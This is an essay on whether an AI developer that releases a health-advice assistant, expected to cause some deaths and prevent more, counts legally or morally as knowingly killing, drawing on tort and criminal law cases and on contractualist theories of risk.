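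Every large manufacturer would be in the same position, as would any government that builds roads. The Code has a defence for people who cause harm to prevent a greater one, and the assistant's developer might use it, since the product saves 150 lives a year. A manufacturer of kitchen knives could hardly do so. A rule under which every large business needs a defence to murder probably defines murder too broadly.

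### Tort law's limit on substantial certainty

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, had the same problem and adopted an explicit limit. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a person intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it or know that it is "substantially certain" to follow. Under comment e, the second part of this definition should apply only when the defendant knows that harm is substantially certain to come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area.

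The comment gives examples of businesses that can predict injuries but, under the test, do not intentionally cause them. A landowner who commissions a tall building can confidently predict that some workers will be seriously injured. A railway can be sure its trains will hurt people over the years, and a maker of knives can be sure some customers will cut themselves.

The classification also matters outside criminal law. Workers' compensation schemes usually stop employees from suing their employer over an accident, but many states make an exception for intentional harm. Liability insurance commonly excludes injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. If predicting that some injuries will happen counted as intending them, building firms would lose their protection from these lawsuits and manufacturers could lose much of their insurance.

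In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (1997), a federal court in Maryland applied much the same limit before the Restatement's final version appeared. Robert Shaw, a non-smoking lorry driver, developed lung cancer after sharing a cab for years with a colleague who smoked. He sued the manufacturer of the colleague's cigarettes for battery, which requires an intentional contact. The court dismissed the battery claim because, although the company may have known that smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, it did not know that the smoke would reach any particular one.

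In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Company* (1985), a copper smelter had released metal particles that settled on a couple's land about four miles away. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the company had the intent needed for trespass, even though it had no wish to harm the couple, because it knew the particles would come down on land like theirs. Unlike the tobacco company's cigarettes, which could be anywhere in the country, the smelter's emissions fell on a known area downwind.

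Comment e draws the line roughly where most people would want it, but it says little about why the law should treat a small class differently from a large one, or how small the class has to be.

### Kenneth Simons's defence of the distinction

The most thorough attempt to justify the distinction is *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), by Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law. Simons contrasts two people who run tunnel projects. One knows from experience that a project of that size will probably kill some workers, however careful the firm is. The other knows that going ahead will very probably kill a particular worker. Simons calls the first person's knowledge statistical and the second's individualized. Both expect a death, but most people would condemn the second far more severely, and Simons thinks they are largely right.

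Part of the explanation is that repeating an act does not by itself make someone more culpable. A surgeon who performs 5,000 operations over a career, each with a one in a thousand chance of killing the patient, is more than 99% certain to lose at least one patient. But if each operation was justified, adding them together does not make her a knowing killer. The same reasoning applies to unjustified risks. A driver who speeds past a school every morning for years may eventually be almost certain to hit a child. He has been reckless many times and may deserve more punishment, but on this view the accumulated risk does not turn his recklessness into knowledge.

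Simons applies a parallel principle to a single act that exposes many people to risk. If exposing a thousand people to a small risk is justifiable for some benefit, exposing a million people to the same risk for a proportionately larger benefit is not more culpable merely because someone is now almost certain to die. This principle fits a software release better than the first does, because one decision exposes everyone.

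These two principles explain why large numbers don't turn a small risk into knowledge, but not why it is so bad for the tunnel builder to proceed knowing that a particular worker will die. For that, Simons relies on an especially strict duty not to impose a highly concentrated risk of serious harm. Suppose that one factory's emissions give a single neighbour a 99% chance of dying, while another's give each of 4.6 million people a one in a million chance. In both cases, the chance that at least one person will die is about 99%. Under this duty, the first factory's conduct is still much worse, because its neighbour has almost no chance of surviving.

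The duty has an uncomfortable result. The second factory will kill 4.6 people on average and the first about one, yet the second attracts less blame. Someone who thinks only the death toll matters will reject this. Defenders of the duty can reply that people commonly accept a one in a million risk in exchange for goods they want, and that nobody could reasonably expect the neighbour to accept near-certain death for the same goods. That reply works only if the 4.6 million people get something in return and the factory has no cheap way to reduce its emissions.

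### When statistical knowledge is worse

Simons's defence allows for several exceptions in which a person with statistical knowledge is no less culpable, and each could apply to an AI developer.

When the group at risk is small, each member's share of the danger is large. If six people must each take a turn with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, and nobody spins the cylinder between turns, one of them is certain to be shot. The organiser does not know who it will be, but each person starts with a one in six chance of dying. The duty against concentrated risk applies even though nobody can identify the victim. Concentrated risk is therefore a better rationale for comment e's "small class" than the size of the group alone.

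Notice of actual harm can also change the assessment. A developer that releases a carefully tested product and later learns that it is killing people has new information about the risk, and often about how to reduce it. If the developer carries on unchanged, it needs a new justification, because it can no longer rely on the judgement it made at release. Having always expected some deaths is a poor justification if the developer could now remove their cause.

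Some harms occur only once total exposure passes a threshold. Ten small discharges of a chemical might do no harm, while an eleventh makes the water poisonous. A factory owner who knows this cannot justify the discharges one at a time, because the safety of each depends on the others. A chatbot could harm one person in a similar way. A single reassuring reply to someone losing touch with reality may do little damage, but hundreds over several months may do a lot. The developer would then have to consider the whole series, since testing any one reply would miss the danger.

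The last exception covers extremely unjustifiable risks, which Simons illustrates with a time bomb and a programmed rifle. Someone who hides a time bomb in a railway station may not know who will be nearby when it explodes. Someone who programs a rifle to fire at random into an enormous crowd may give each person only a tiny chance of being hit. In both cases, the fact that the victim was statistical is no defense to a charge of knowing killing. Such risks have no legitimate purpose, so there was no justified act to repeat or extend.

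The bomb and rifle examples show that not knowing the victim's name cannot be what excuses a manufacturer. The manufacturer's case must differ from these examples in how concentrated the risk is and how good the reasons are for imposing it.

### Heinzerling's case that statistical killing is knowing killing

In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*, Heinzerling (2006) defends a moral commitment against knowing killing and says it should play a part in environmental decisions, where economic analysis has largely displaced moral argument. In her view, a regulator that allows pollution it expects to kill people, because preventing it would cost too much, is permitting a knowing killing. She regards the commitment as incompatible with cost-benefit analysis.

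Much of this reasoning comes from Heinzerling's earlier essay on statistical people. She points out that nobody thinks one person may shoot another merely because the death is worth $10 million to the killer and official figures value a life at less. Yet policymakers use that kind of comparison for people who will die from pollution. She argues that the victims' anonymity cannot explain the difference, because anyone in danger can be described either as an individual or as a statistic. A legal right that depends on the description gives the least protection to people society already finds easy to ignore.

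Heinzerling is clearly right about anonymity, as the time bomb shows, but Simons's account does not rely on it. Under his principles, the person who shoots someone for $10 million differs from the owner of a well-run factory. The shooter imposes a concentrated risk on one victim, who gets nothing from it, while the owner imposes a small risk on many people, most of whom may also benefit from what the factory makes. If both are knowing killers, then so are the surgeon, the railway and the council that builds a road. Heinzerling would have to say either that all of them do something gravely wrong or that some knowing killings are acceptable because of their benefits, and the second answer brings back the weighing she wanted to exclude.

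Simons's reply is less effective against her point about descriptions. The risk from the drug interaction looks evenly spread until the developer searches for the people who bear it, so a rule that blames only concentrated risks may reward a company for not looking. The law partly addresses this through wilful blindness. A person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it, but this doesn't apply to a company that suspects nothing.

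In *Climate Homicide*, Arkush and Braman (2024) apply the idea of knowing killing to criminal law, arguing that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they do not assess. They acknowledge that no prosecutor was bringing a homicide case over any climate-related death. Their argument relies on more than predicted deaths. They describe the companies' conduct as exceptionally egregious and emphasise what the companies knew and what they did with that knowledge. Those features fit Simons's exceptions for persistence after notice and for extremely unjustifiable risk. A developer that tested its product, published the results and fixed the faults it found would be much harder to prosecute on the same theory.

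### Classifying a release

Whether the developer "knew" that it would kill someone depends first on which act a court examines. A single answer has a one in ten million chance of causing a death, but the decision to release the assistant is practically certain to cause at least one. A company that runs the model on its own computers also decides every day to keep it running, while a company that publishes the weights decides once for all later use. Under Simons's principles, a court doesn't have to choose among these descriptions, because neither repeating an answer nor adding users is enough to turn a small risk into knowledge.

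The literal test also works poorly for faults that affect many users at once. A developer facing a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault that kills 1,000 people is nowhere near practically certain of causing a death. The literal test would therefore excuse this developer but condemn one whose product kills 50 people in scattered accidents, even though the hidden fault might well be the worse danger. Recklessness handles the case more sensibly, because a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths is plainly a substantial risk, and the developer's liability then depends on whether it had a good enough reason to take that risk.

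If engineers then find the fault, the chance that it exists rises from one in twenty to 100%. A developer that left the assistant running unchanged would then expect about 1,000 deaths, and would find the decision very hard to justify even though each user's risk would still be small.

The rare drug interaction falls somewhere between a risk to the whole public and a risk to one person. The 200,000 people who take both drugs are a defined group, but a large and scattered one, and the interaction harms only one in 10,000 of them in a given year. They would probably not count as a "small class of potential victims within a localized area", but the 40 patients of a single clinic might. If a dosing tool gave each of those patients a one in ten chance of death, there would be a 98.5% chance of at least one death, and a court could fairly conclude that a developer aware of those numbers knew the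 tool would kill someone.

| Situation | Chance of at least one death | Risk to each person | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors among 50 million users | Almost 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Statistical knowledge; negligence if the developer omitted reasonable safeguards |
| Hidden fault that may kill 1,000 users | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Recklessness if the developer knew of the risk and had no good reason to take it |
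| Interaction between two drugs, 200,000 users | Almost 100% | 1 in 10,000 | Recklessness if the developer knew and omitted an easy safeguard |
| Faulty dosing tool at one clinic, 40 patients | 98.5% | 1 in 10 | Knowledge, or something close to it |

Restricting a release does not usually move a developer down this table. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users exposes a smaller class of people, but it has only a one in a thousand chance of killing any of them in a year. A small trial raises the problem of knowledge only if the participants are in unusual danger.

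Software challenges one of Simons's principles, because adding users leaves a decision as justifiable as before only if the cost of making the product safer grows with the number of users. A railway that doubles its track needs twice as many fences, but a developer can often protect every user by correcting a model once. Suppose that a safeguard against the drug interaction costs $2 million and would prevent all 20 deaths in a year, at $100,000 per death prevented. If the assistant had 50,000 users instead of 50 million, the same safeguard would prevent one death in 50 years, at a first-year cost of $100 million per expected death. The small developer might reasonably leave it out, but the large one would have no excuse for doing so. Having more users can therefore make an otherwise acceptable risk reckless, though it still does not mean that the large developer kills knowingly.

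It can also be hard to decide whose knowledge counts. A user might tell the assistant that she takes both drugs and has started to feel faint. The company's computers now hold enough information to show that she in particular is in danger, but no employee has read it. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is normally guilty of a crime such as homicide only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the conduct. The software's processing does not meet that test. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging what an AI system does by objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of trying to establish its state of mind. They would place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the system.

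### Liability without knowledge

A developer that is not found to have killed knowingly can still be found reckless or negligent, and both findings require a judgement about how likely the harm was. That probability is hard to define because it depends on which facts are counted. Given every fact about the world, a death that happened was certain to happen, so its probability was one. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have known, but it is not obvious how much a reasonable person knows about an unusual danger.

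Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, finds a solution in the Code's wording, under which the jury assesses the risk from "the circumstances known to him". On Johnson's reading, the jury takes the facts the defendant knew and works out how probable harm was given those facts. Mistaken beliefs do not count, because they are not knowledge, and neither do facts the defendant was unaware of. American courts already use this method to decide whether the police had good enough grounds for a search.

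For the assistant, this means that a manager's unfounded confidence would not reduce the risk. If the manager had test results pointing to 50 deaths a year, the jury would start from those results. But the jury would count an undiscovered fault only as the chance, given the known evidence, that such a fault existed.

English law has come close to the same rule. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes that would have revealed a life-threatening condition, and the boy later died. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter because the jury had to judge the risk of death from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have told her. Awkwardly, a developer that skipped a test might try to make a similar argument, although skipping it could still be negligent in a civil case, where the standard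 is reasonable care.

Probability matters even when the victim was nearby. Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour, faced a murder charge in California that depended partly on whether keeping the dogs carried a "high probability of causing death". Sharan Ann Williams left her two children with her boyfriend in a house without utilities, where he often used candles, and the children died in a fire. A Texas jury found that she had been reckless, but, as Johnson reports, the state's highest criminal court ordered her acquittal. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that a developer's decision was more like Knoller's than Williams's, even though the risk to each user was minute.

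Prosecutors who charge companies over deaths tend to use the lesser categories of homicide. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide rather than murder after three teenagers died when their Ford Pinto caught fire in 1978. The jury acquitted the company. In 2020 the Californian electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. It was convicted even though nobody could have named those 84 people when it neglected the equipment.

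Legislators can also make it a crime to create a danger, so that prosecutors need not prove that anybody knew a death would follow. The US Clean Water Act has an offence of "knowing endangerment", with a maximum penalty for individuals of 15 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, gives the example of a business owner who orders deadly waste dumped in a river that the owner knows people drink from. The defendant must know that the act puts someone in imminent danger, which is easier to prove than knowledge that a death is practically certain. No equivalent exists for AI products in general, and one that copied the word "imminent" might not cover a risk of one in a million.

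Most families of victims would rely on civil law, as people suing chatbot companies already have. In a negligence case, they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. In a product liability case, they could instead argue that the assistant had a defective design or inadequate warnings. American courts often test a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. A design that included the safeguard against the drug interaction is a good candidate for such an alternative. The developer's estimate of 50 deaths would help show that the harm was foreseeable, whether or not the estimate amounted to knowledge in criminal law.

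Recent legislation has removed some defences that AI companies might have used. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not the developer's state of mind.

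State of mind matters again for punitive damages, which are awarded to punish the defendant, in addition to compensation for the victim. In California a jury can award them for "conscious disregard" of other people's safety, as well as for deliberate harm. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence and, if the defendant is a company, must connect the conduct to a director, officer or managing agent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), which also concerned a burning Pinto, the California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages of $3.5 million, which the trial judge had reduced from $125 million. It was enough that Ford's managers had consciously disregarded the probability that somebody would be hurt, even if they did not know who.

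In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe, even if the developer was not reckless or malicious. Weil's reason is that no court could collect compensation after a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The damages are meant to deter developers and do not imply that they are more blameworthy.

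The US Constitution limits how far a court can punish a developer for its statistical victims. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the widow of an Oregon smoker had won $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming people outside the case. If one family sued over the health assistant, the other 49 expected deaths could help show that the developer had behaved badly, but the jury could not add a penalty for each of them.

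## Whether it is wrong to impose the risk

Even a developer that did not fear prosecution would have to decide whether it is right to release the health-advice assistant. The developer expects the product to cause 50 deaths a year and prevent 150, mostly among different people, and it cannot name anyone in either group. Philosophers disagree about whether a harm counts for less when nobody can say who will suffer it.

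### Counting every death equally

The simplest view is that identified and statistical lives "all have the same equal worth", in the words of Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, whom Żuradzki quotes. They defended this view in a debate over AIDS in Africa, where spending on prevention might save more people than treating those already ill. On this view, a net saving of 100 lives a year justifies releasing the assistant, unless another option, such as releasing it with a safeguard, would save more.

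The view is harder to accept when it extends beyond deaths. Someone who adds up harms of every size must conclude that curing enough headaches is better than saving a life. Most people reject that conclusion, and much of the philosophy of risk is an attempt to explain why in a way that would not also rule out vaccines and cars.

Caspar Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives statistical people slightly less weight. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), he considers whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves that nobody in particular is worse off. Żuradzki explains the argument with five women in danger. If a rescuer does nothing, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four, chosen at random. The rescuer can save Alice or prevent the other death, but not both. Saving Alice is very good for one person. If chance truly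 decides who else dies, there may be no fact about which of the four the other action would save, so it is only moderately good for each of them, raising her chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects and spread bad ones, so the rescuer should save Alice.

This preference is only a tiebreaker, since Hare holds that we have a stronger obligation to aid two statistical people than to aid one identified person. The preference also disappears if there is a fact about who would have died, even if nobody can discover it. Żuradzki finds this arbitrary, because the choice between two vaccines could then depend on whether one of them fails at random or because of a gene. The assistant's case compares 150 deaths with 50, so a tiebreaker cannot change the result.

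### Justifying an act to each person

Contractualists do not add up harms in this way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his theory, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection usually prevails, however many people are on the other side.

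In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is trapped under live equipment at a television station and in severe pain. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for twenty minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in agony for an hour. Scanlon says the station must free Jones even if hundreds of millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

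Jones's pain is certain, whereas the harm from most products is not. Contractualists must therefore decide whether to weigh each person's objection by their prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante) or by what actually happens to them (ex post).

### Judging by each person's prospects

Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a million children will all die of a virus unless somebody vaccinates them, and three vaccines are possible. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) retells the example with numbers. Suppose that a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where death is 0 and a life in full health is 10.

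| Vaccine | Result | Each child's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg permanently paralysed | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

To choose between vaccines 1 and 2, Frick considers one child, Ann. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2, because 9.99 is better than 8. The same is true of every other child. Vaccine 2 will kill nobody directly, but it will fail to save about 1,000 of the children. The doctor can still tell each of those families that she did what was best for their child, given what she knew. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, similarly argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts can together make up an act towards a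 group.

Vaccine 3 leads to about the same number of deaths, but the doctor could not offer the 1,000 known children that justification. Each would lose 8 points by receiving vaccine 3 instead of vaccine 1, while each of the others would gain only 2. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 1, even though vaccine 3 produces more total well-being.

The assistant looks like vaccine 2. Each year, an average user has a one in a million chance of dying because of it and a three in a million chance of being saved by it. If every user has these average chances, release is in everyone's interest, and the ex ante version permits it.

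Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, replies that this still adds up harms and benefits across people, only indirectly. When a risk is spread evenly, the option that is best for each person beforehand is usually also best in total. That is awkward for a theory meant to replace adding up, but it doesn't count against releasing the assistant.

More seriously, the verdict can depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. Suppose that doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has erased their names. Each child's prospects are now 9.99, so the vaccine that Frick rejected becomes acceptable. Rüger objects that nothing important has changed, since the same 1,000 children are doomed.

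In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one hostage in a weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will stop the bullets but leave them permanently disfigured, with a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so ex ante contractualism favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter. Frick could answer that every hostage, thinking only of themselves, would choose the same gamble, but he would know that one of them was certain to die.

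The ex ante version also favours people whose losses are certain. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz, which Fried describes, 100 labourers are working in a field with a hidden mine. Someone nearby can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. Otherwise, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each labourer has a one in 100 chance of that injury, so each one's objection is only a tenth as strong as the objection to pneumonia, and the comparison favours leaving the mine armed. A company's managers are often in a similar position, because they can predict what they will lose from a delay, while the risk to each user is tiny. Taken alone, the ex ante comparison might even favour protecting one manager's bonus over preventing 50 expected deaths.

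Frick accepts that his version cannot be the whole of morality. He calls the reasons that come from individual objections reasons of equity, and allows that reasons of well-being can outweigh them when enough lives are at stake. This lets him say that the managers should forgo the bonus, but he then needs a rule for when the number of lives matters.

### Judging by what finally happens

Scanlon's original theory, on the usual reading, is ex post: we assess a principle as if each person already knew how it would turn out for them. Anyone who will die under the principle can object with the full weight of a death, however small the risk was beforehand. On this view, vaccines 2 and 3 are equally objectionable because both leave children dead, and vaccine 1 is the right choice.

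In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka proposes discounting objections by the chance that somebody will suffer the harm, not by each person's own chance of suffering it. It then makes no difference that nobody knows who the victim will be. The assistant's scattered errors are practically certain to kill somebody, so the objection to them counts in full. If a hidden fault has a 5% chance of existing, the objection to it would get a twentieth of its full weight.

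The ex post version would let someone object to almost every useful activity, because almost all of them eventually kill someone. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, and each child has a one in a million chance of dying from it. About 100 children will die, and any of them could object that a death is worse than an illness. Fried uses the economist John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for a world in which somebody can veto nearly every action. Elizabeth Ashford discussed the same problem in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003). According to Fried, Ashford regards judging principles by their actual effects on particular people as the theory's central commitment. If so, Scanlon would have to give up that commitment to escape gridlock by switching to prospects.

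Scanlon himself replied that people may impose risks if they take adequate precautions. A company may build television towers even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, if it is careful and the workers agree to the risk. Fried doubts that this avoids adding up different people's injuries. To decide whether another safety rail is required, somebody must compare its cost with the injuries it would prevent, including how many there would be.

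Others reply that people who expect to benefit from a risky activity give up their objection to it. This would make vaccination permissible, but it relies on the ex ante version's reasoning. It also doesn't justify imposing the risk on bystanders, who don't expect to benefit. Scanlon has since changed his position, as Rüger notes, and credited an early draft of Frick's article for the change.

Gridlock is less of a threat to the assistant than to most products, because people die whichever option the developer chooses. If it releases the assistant, 50 people can each object that they would otherwise have lived. If it doesn't, 150 can say the same. The strongest objections on the two sides are equal, and Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such a tie, so the developer may release the assistant. The developer of a chatbot that caused 50 deaths a year and offered only entertainment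 could not defend its release this way.

### Francis's alternative

Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that both versions are wrong. He starts from partial aggregation, the view that many smaller harms can outweigh a somewhat greater one (enough lost limbs can outweigh a death), but no number of trivial harms, such as headaches, can outweigh a death.

Francis argues against the ex ante version with a case in which a rescuer can either save Ted, a Californian who will certainly die without help, or protect eight million New Yorkers, 800 of whom a lottery will otherwise pick to die. Each New Yorker faces a one in 10,000 chance of death. If only individual prospects matter, Ted's claim is so much stronger that the rescuer should save him and let 800 people die. Francis considers this plainly false. Bastian Steuwer defends the verdict, saying that describing the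 lottery as 800 deaths instead of eight million small risks assumes what the critic needs to prove. Francis answers that both descriptions are accurate and that 800 people really will die.

Francis argues against the ex post version by imagining a lottery with 100 million tickets, one of which kills its holder. Ninety-nine million people have each been forced to take a ticket. A rescuer can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so an ex post theorist has to treat the case as though one person, Ted, held all 99 million tickets. In that case, the rescuer should clearly save Ted from a 99% chance of death rather than prevent the broken fingers.

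But suppose only Bill has been forced to enter, with a single ticket. It would then be fine to save the fingers, just as it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though car journeys put pedestrians at some risk. Bill faces the same danger in the full lottery. Francis argues that if the fingers count against Bill's claim when he is alone, they should still count when millions of others face the same danger, because no one in the lottery bears a 99% risk. Treating the crowd as one endangered person would ignore that its members are separate people.

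Francis's solution is to separate three things that philosophers usually measure together:

- **Weight:** how much a claim adds to its side. This depends on the person's expected loss, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability.
- **Power to exclude:** whether a claim is strong enough to make trivial claims on the other side irrelevant. This also depends on expected loss.
- **Resistance to exclusion:** whether a claim still counts beside a very strong one. This depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, however unlikely it is.

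He applies these to a choice between 100 Texans who face certain death and eight million New Yorkers who face a one in 10,000 chance that all of them will be killed. A New Yorker's expected loss is tiny, but what he or she might lose is a life, so the claim still counts beside a Texan's. The rescuer can then add up the two sides:

100 × 1 = 100 expected deaths among the Texans

8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 expected deaths among the New Yorkers

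The rescuer should protect New York, although there is a 99.99% chance that doing so will save nobody. The most common ex ante and ex post theories imply that the rescuer should save the Texans instead.

On Francis's theory, a tiny risk has little power to exclude other claims, so he accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that enough trivial benefits can outweigh a statistical death. His example is in-flight entertainment. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet few people think it obvious that airlines should do without the systems. Stopping production would seem more plausible if the factories leaked a chemical sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. Someone who thinks the two cases should have the same answer will find Francis's theory too permissive.

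For an average user of the assistant, the expected benefit is three times the expected harm. Nobody with those prospects has a claim against release, so Francis's theory permits it too.

### The 200,000 users at higher risk

Users who take both of the interacting drugs do not have average prospects. If the 150 lives that the assistant saves are spread evenly among its users, the chances per million people each year are:

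| Users | Number | Killed by the assistant | Saved by the assistant | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking both drugs | 200,000 | 100 | 3 | 97 more deaths |
| Everyone else | 49,800,000 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 fewer deaths |

The assistant does the 200,000 far more harm than good. Each year it causes about 19 more deaths among them than it prevents, while among everyone else it prevents about 119 more than it causes. Withholding it only from the 200,000 would therefore save about 119 lives a year on balance, compared with 100 if everyone had it. A safeguard that protected them from the interaction but left them the rest of the service would do slightly better. On every view discussed so far, one of these two options is better than an unrestricted release.

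The views disagree if the developer can neither fix the fault nor tell who takes both drugs. Counting deaths equally still favours release, as does the ex post version if numbers break the tie. Francis's theory also favours release, because everyone's possible loss is a life and the total of 119 is greater than 19. But on the ex ante version alone, one person in the group has an objection about 40 times as strong as anyone else's objection to losing the assistant. The developer would then have to withhold the assistant, and 100 more people would die each year, unless it also accepted Frick's further reasons to do with well-being.

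The same version permitted release until the developer discovered the group, so, as Żuradzki warns, right and wrong depend partly on how willing a decision-maker is to look. Frick partly answers this by saying that a doctor may use a vaccine without finding out whom it will fail if the test would be extremely expensive, but not if it is simple and free. A developer that could find the group with a few hundred thousand well-chosen test questions could hardly claim that the search was too expensive.

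A limited budget raises another conflict. Suppose the developer can afford either the drug safeguard, which prevents 20 deaths, or a general improvement that prevents 25 of the 30 deaths among everyone else. The general improvement would save more lives, but the safeguard would protect the people in most danger. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses this tension, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had identified in public health. John thinks that ex ante contractualism explains many people's intuitions about such cases but may not supply a complete ethics of risk. The gap is only five lives and the drug users are in far greater danger, so choosing the safeguard seems defensible, though it would be much harder to defend if the general improvement saved 200.

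### People who gain nothing or have not agreed

Suppose that five of the 50 people who die are pedestrians, killed by drivers who took too much of a sedative on the assistant's advice. If 100 million people who never use the product share this danger, each has a one in 20 million chance of dying in a year and gets nothing in return, so nobody can justify the release to them as being in their interest.

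Even so, the release may still be permissible. On the ex ante version, a pedestrian's objection is about 40 times weaker than a user's objection to losing a net benefit of roughly two in a million. Counting deaths equally also permits the release, as does Francis's theory. Pedestrians already accept similar risks from ambulances, delivery vans and other people's trips to hospital, and most of them benefit from some of those journeys. The argument is weaker if the same people bear the risks of many products and share few of the benefits. It fails if the danger falls mainly on one household or street, where something like Simons's stricter duty against concentrated risk would apply.

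Consent helps to justify a risk only if people know roughly what the risk is. A user who accepts one chance in a million for better advice has not agreed to one in 10,000. Once the developer knows about the interaction, it should tell users which two drugs are involved, so that those who take both can avoid asking about them. Pedestrians cannot practically give consent, and requiring it from all 100 million would bring back gridlock. Fried adds that the value of consent depends on whether the risk was reasonable to begin with. Signed consent would not excuse a developer that left out a cheap safeguard.

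### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If so, each of the 50 deaths the assistant causes should count for more than each of the 150 it prevents, because a developer that never releases it lets people die but kills nobody. Since release prevents three deaths for each one it causes, it is still better unless causing a death is at least three times as bad as failing to prevent one.

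The distinction between killing and letting die matters most for the ex post version of contractualism. Fried points out that contractualists can break a tie between two deaths either by counting heads or by giving priority to the person whom the agent would kill. Counting heads permits the assistant's release. But if the objection to being killed is stronger than the objection to being left to die, release is wrong because it would kill 50 people, however many others the assistant would save.

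The rule against doing harm matters less when the danger and the protection fall on the same person. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in 100 if three in 100 would otherwise die of the disease, because each patient is better off taking the chance. The assistant offers its average user the same ratio of benefit to harm. In a footnote, Francis mentions a proposal by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh that the rule should apply only when an action makes someone significantly worse off in expectation. Unruh was writing about the distant and unpredictable effects of everything people do, but the proposal also fits a software release well. It would allow the benefits and harms to ordinary users to be weighed as usual, while giving special protection to the 200,000. It might not protect pedestrians, who are also worse off, but perhaps not significantly.

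The ambulance cases of the American philosopher Frances Kamm show that agreeing to a policy doesn't settle how to treat someone the policy is about to kill. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But she thinks it may not stop a driver from braking for a pedestrian in the road, even when braking would mean that the five patients die, because by then the risk can no longer be in the pedestrian's interest. Fried replies that the pedestrian is the same person before and after the danger becomes clear, and that contractualists must explain why the later objection should override the earlier agreement. The developer would face this problem if it could see that a particular user was about to follow a fatal answer. It can usually avoid the dilemma, since it can warn one user without abandoning 150 others.

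### Where the views agree and where they differ

All these views require the developer to fix a known cause of death when the repair takes little money or effort and harms nobody else. They also support looking for groups at unusual risk if the search is a small burden compared with the deaths it might prevent. Except for an ex post theory that always puts deaths caused ahead of deaths prevented, they all permit the assistant's release if it saves more people than it kills and improves the prospects of every group that the developer can reasonably identify.

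They come apart when one person's certain loss competes with many small risks, or when the benefits are much less serious than death:

| Decision | Counting harms equally | Ex ante version alone | Ex post version, numbers breaking ties | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one named user from certain death, or fix a fault that will kill 20 of 50 million users | Fix the fault | Save the named user | Fix the fault | Fix the fault |
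| Release the assistant when nobody can fix the drug interaction or exclude those at risk | Release | Withhold | Release | Release |
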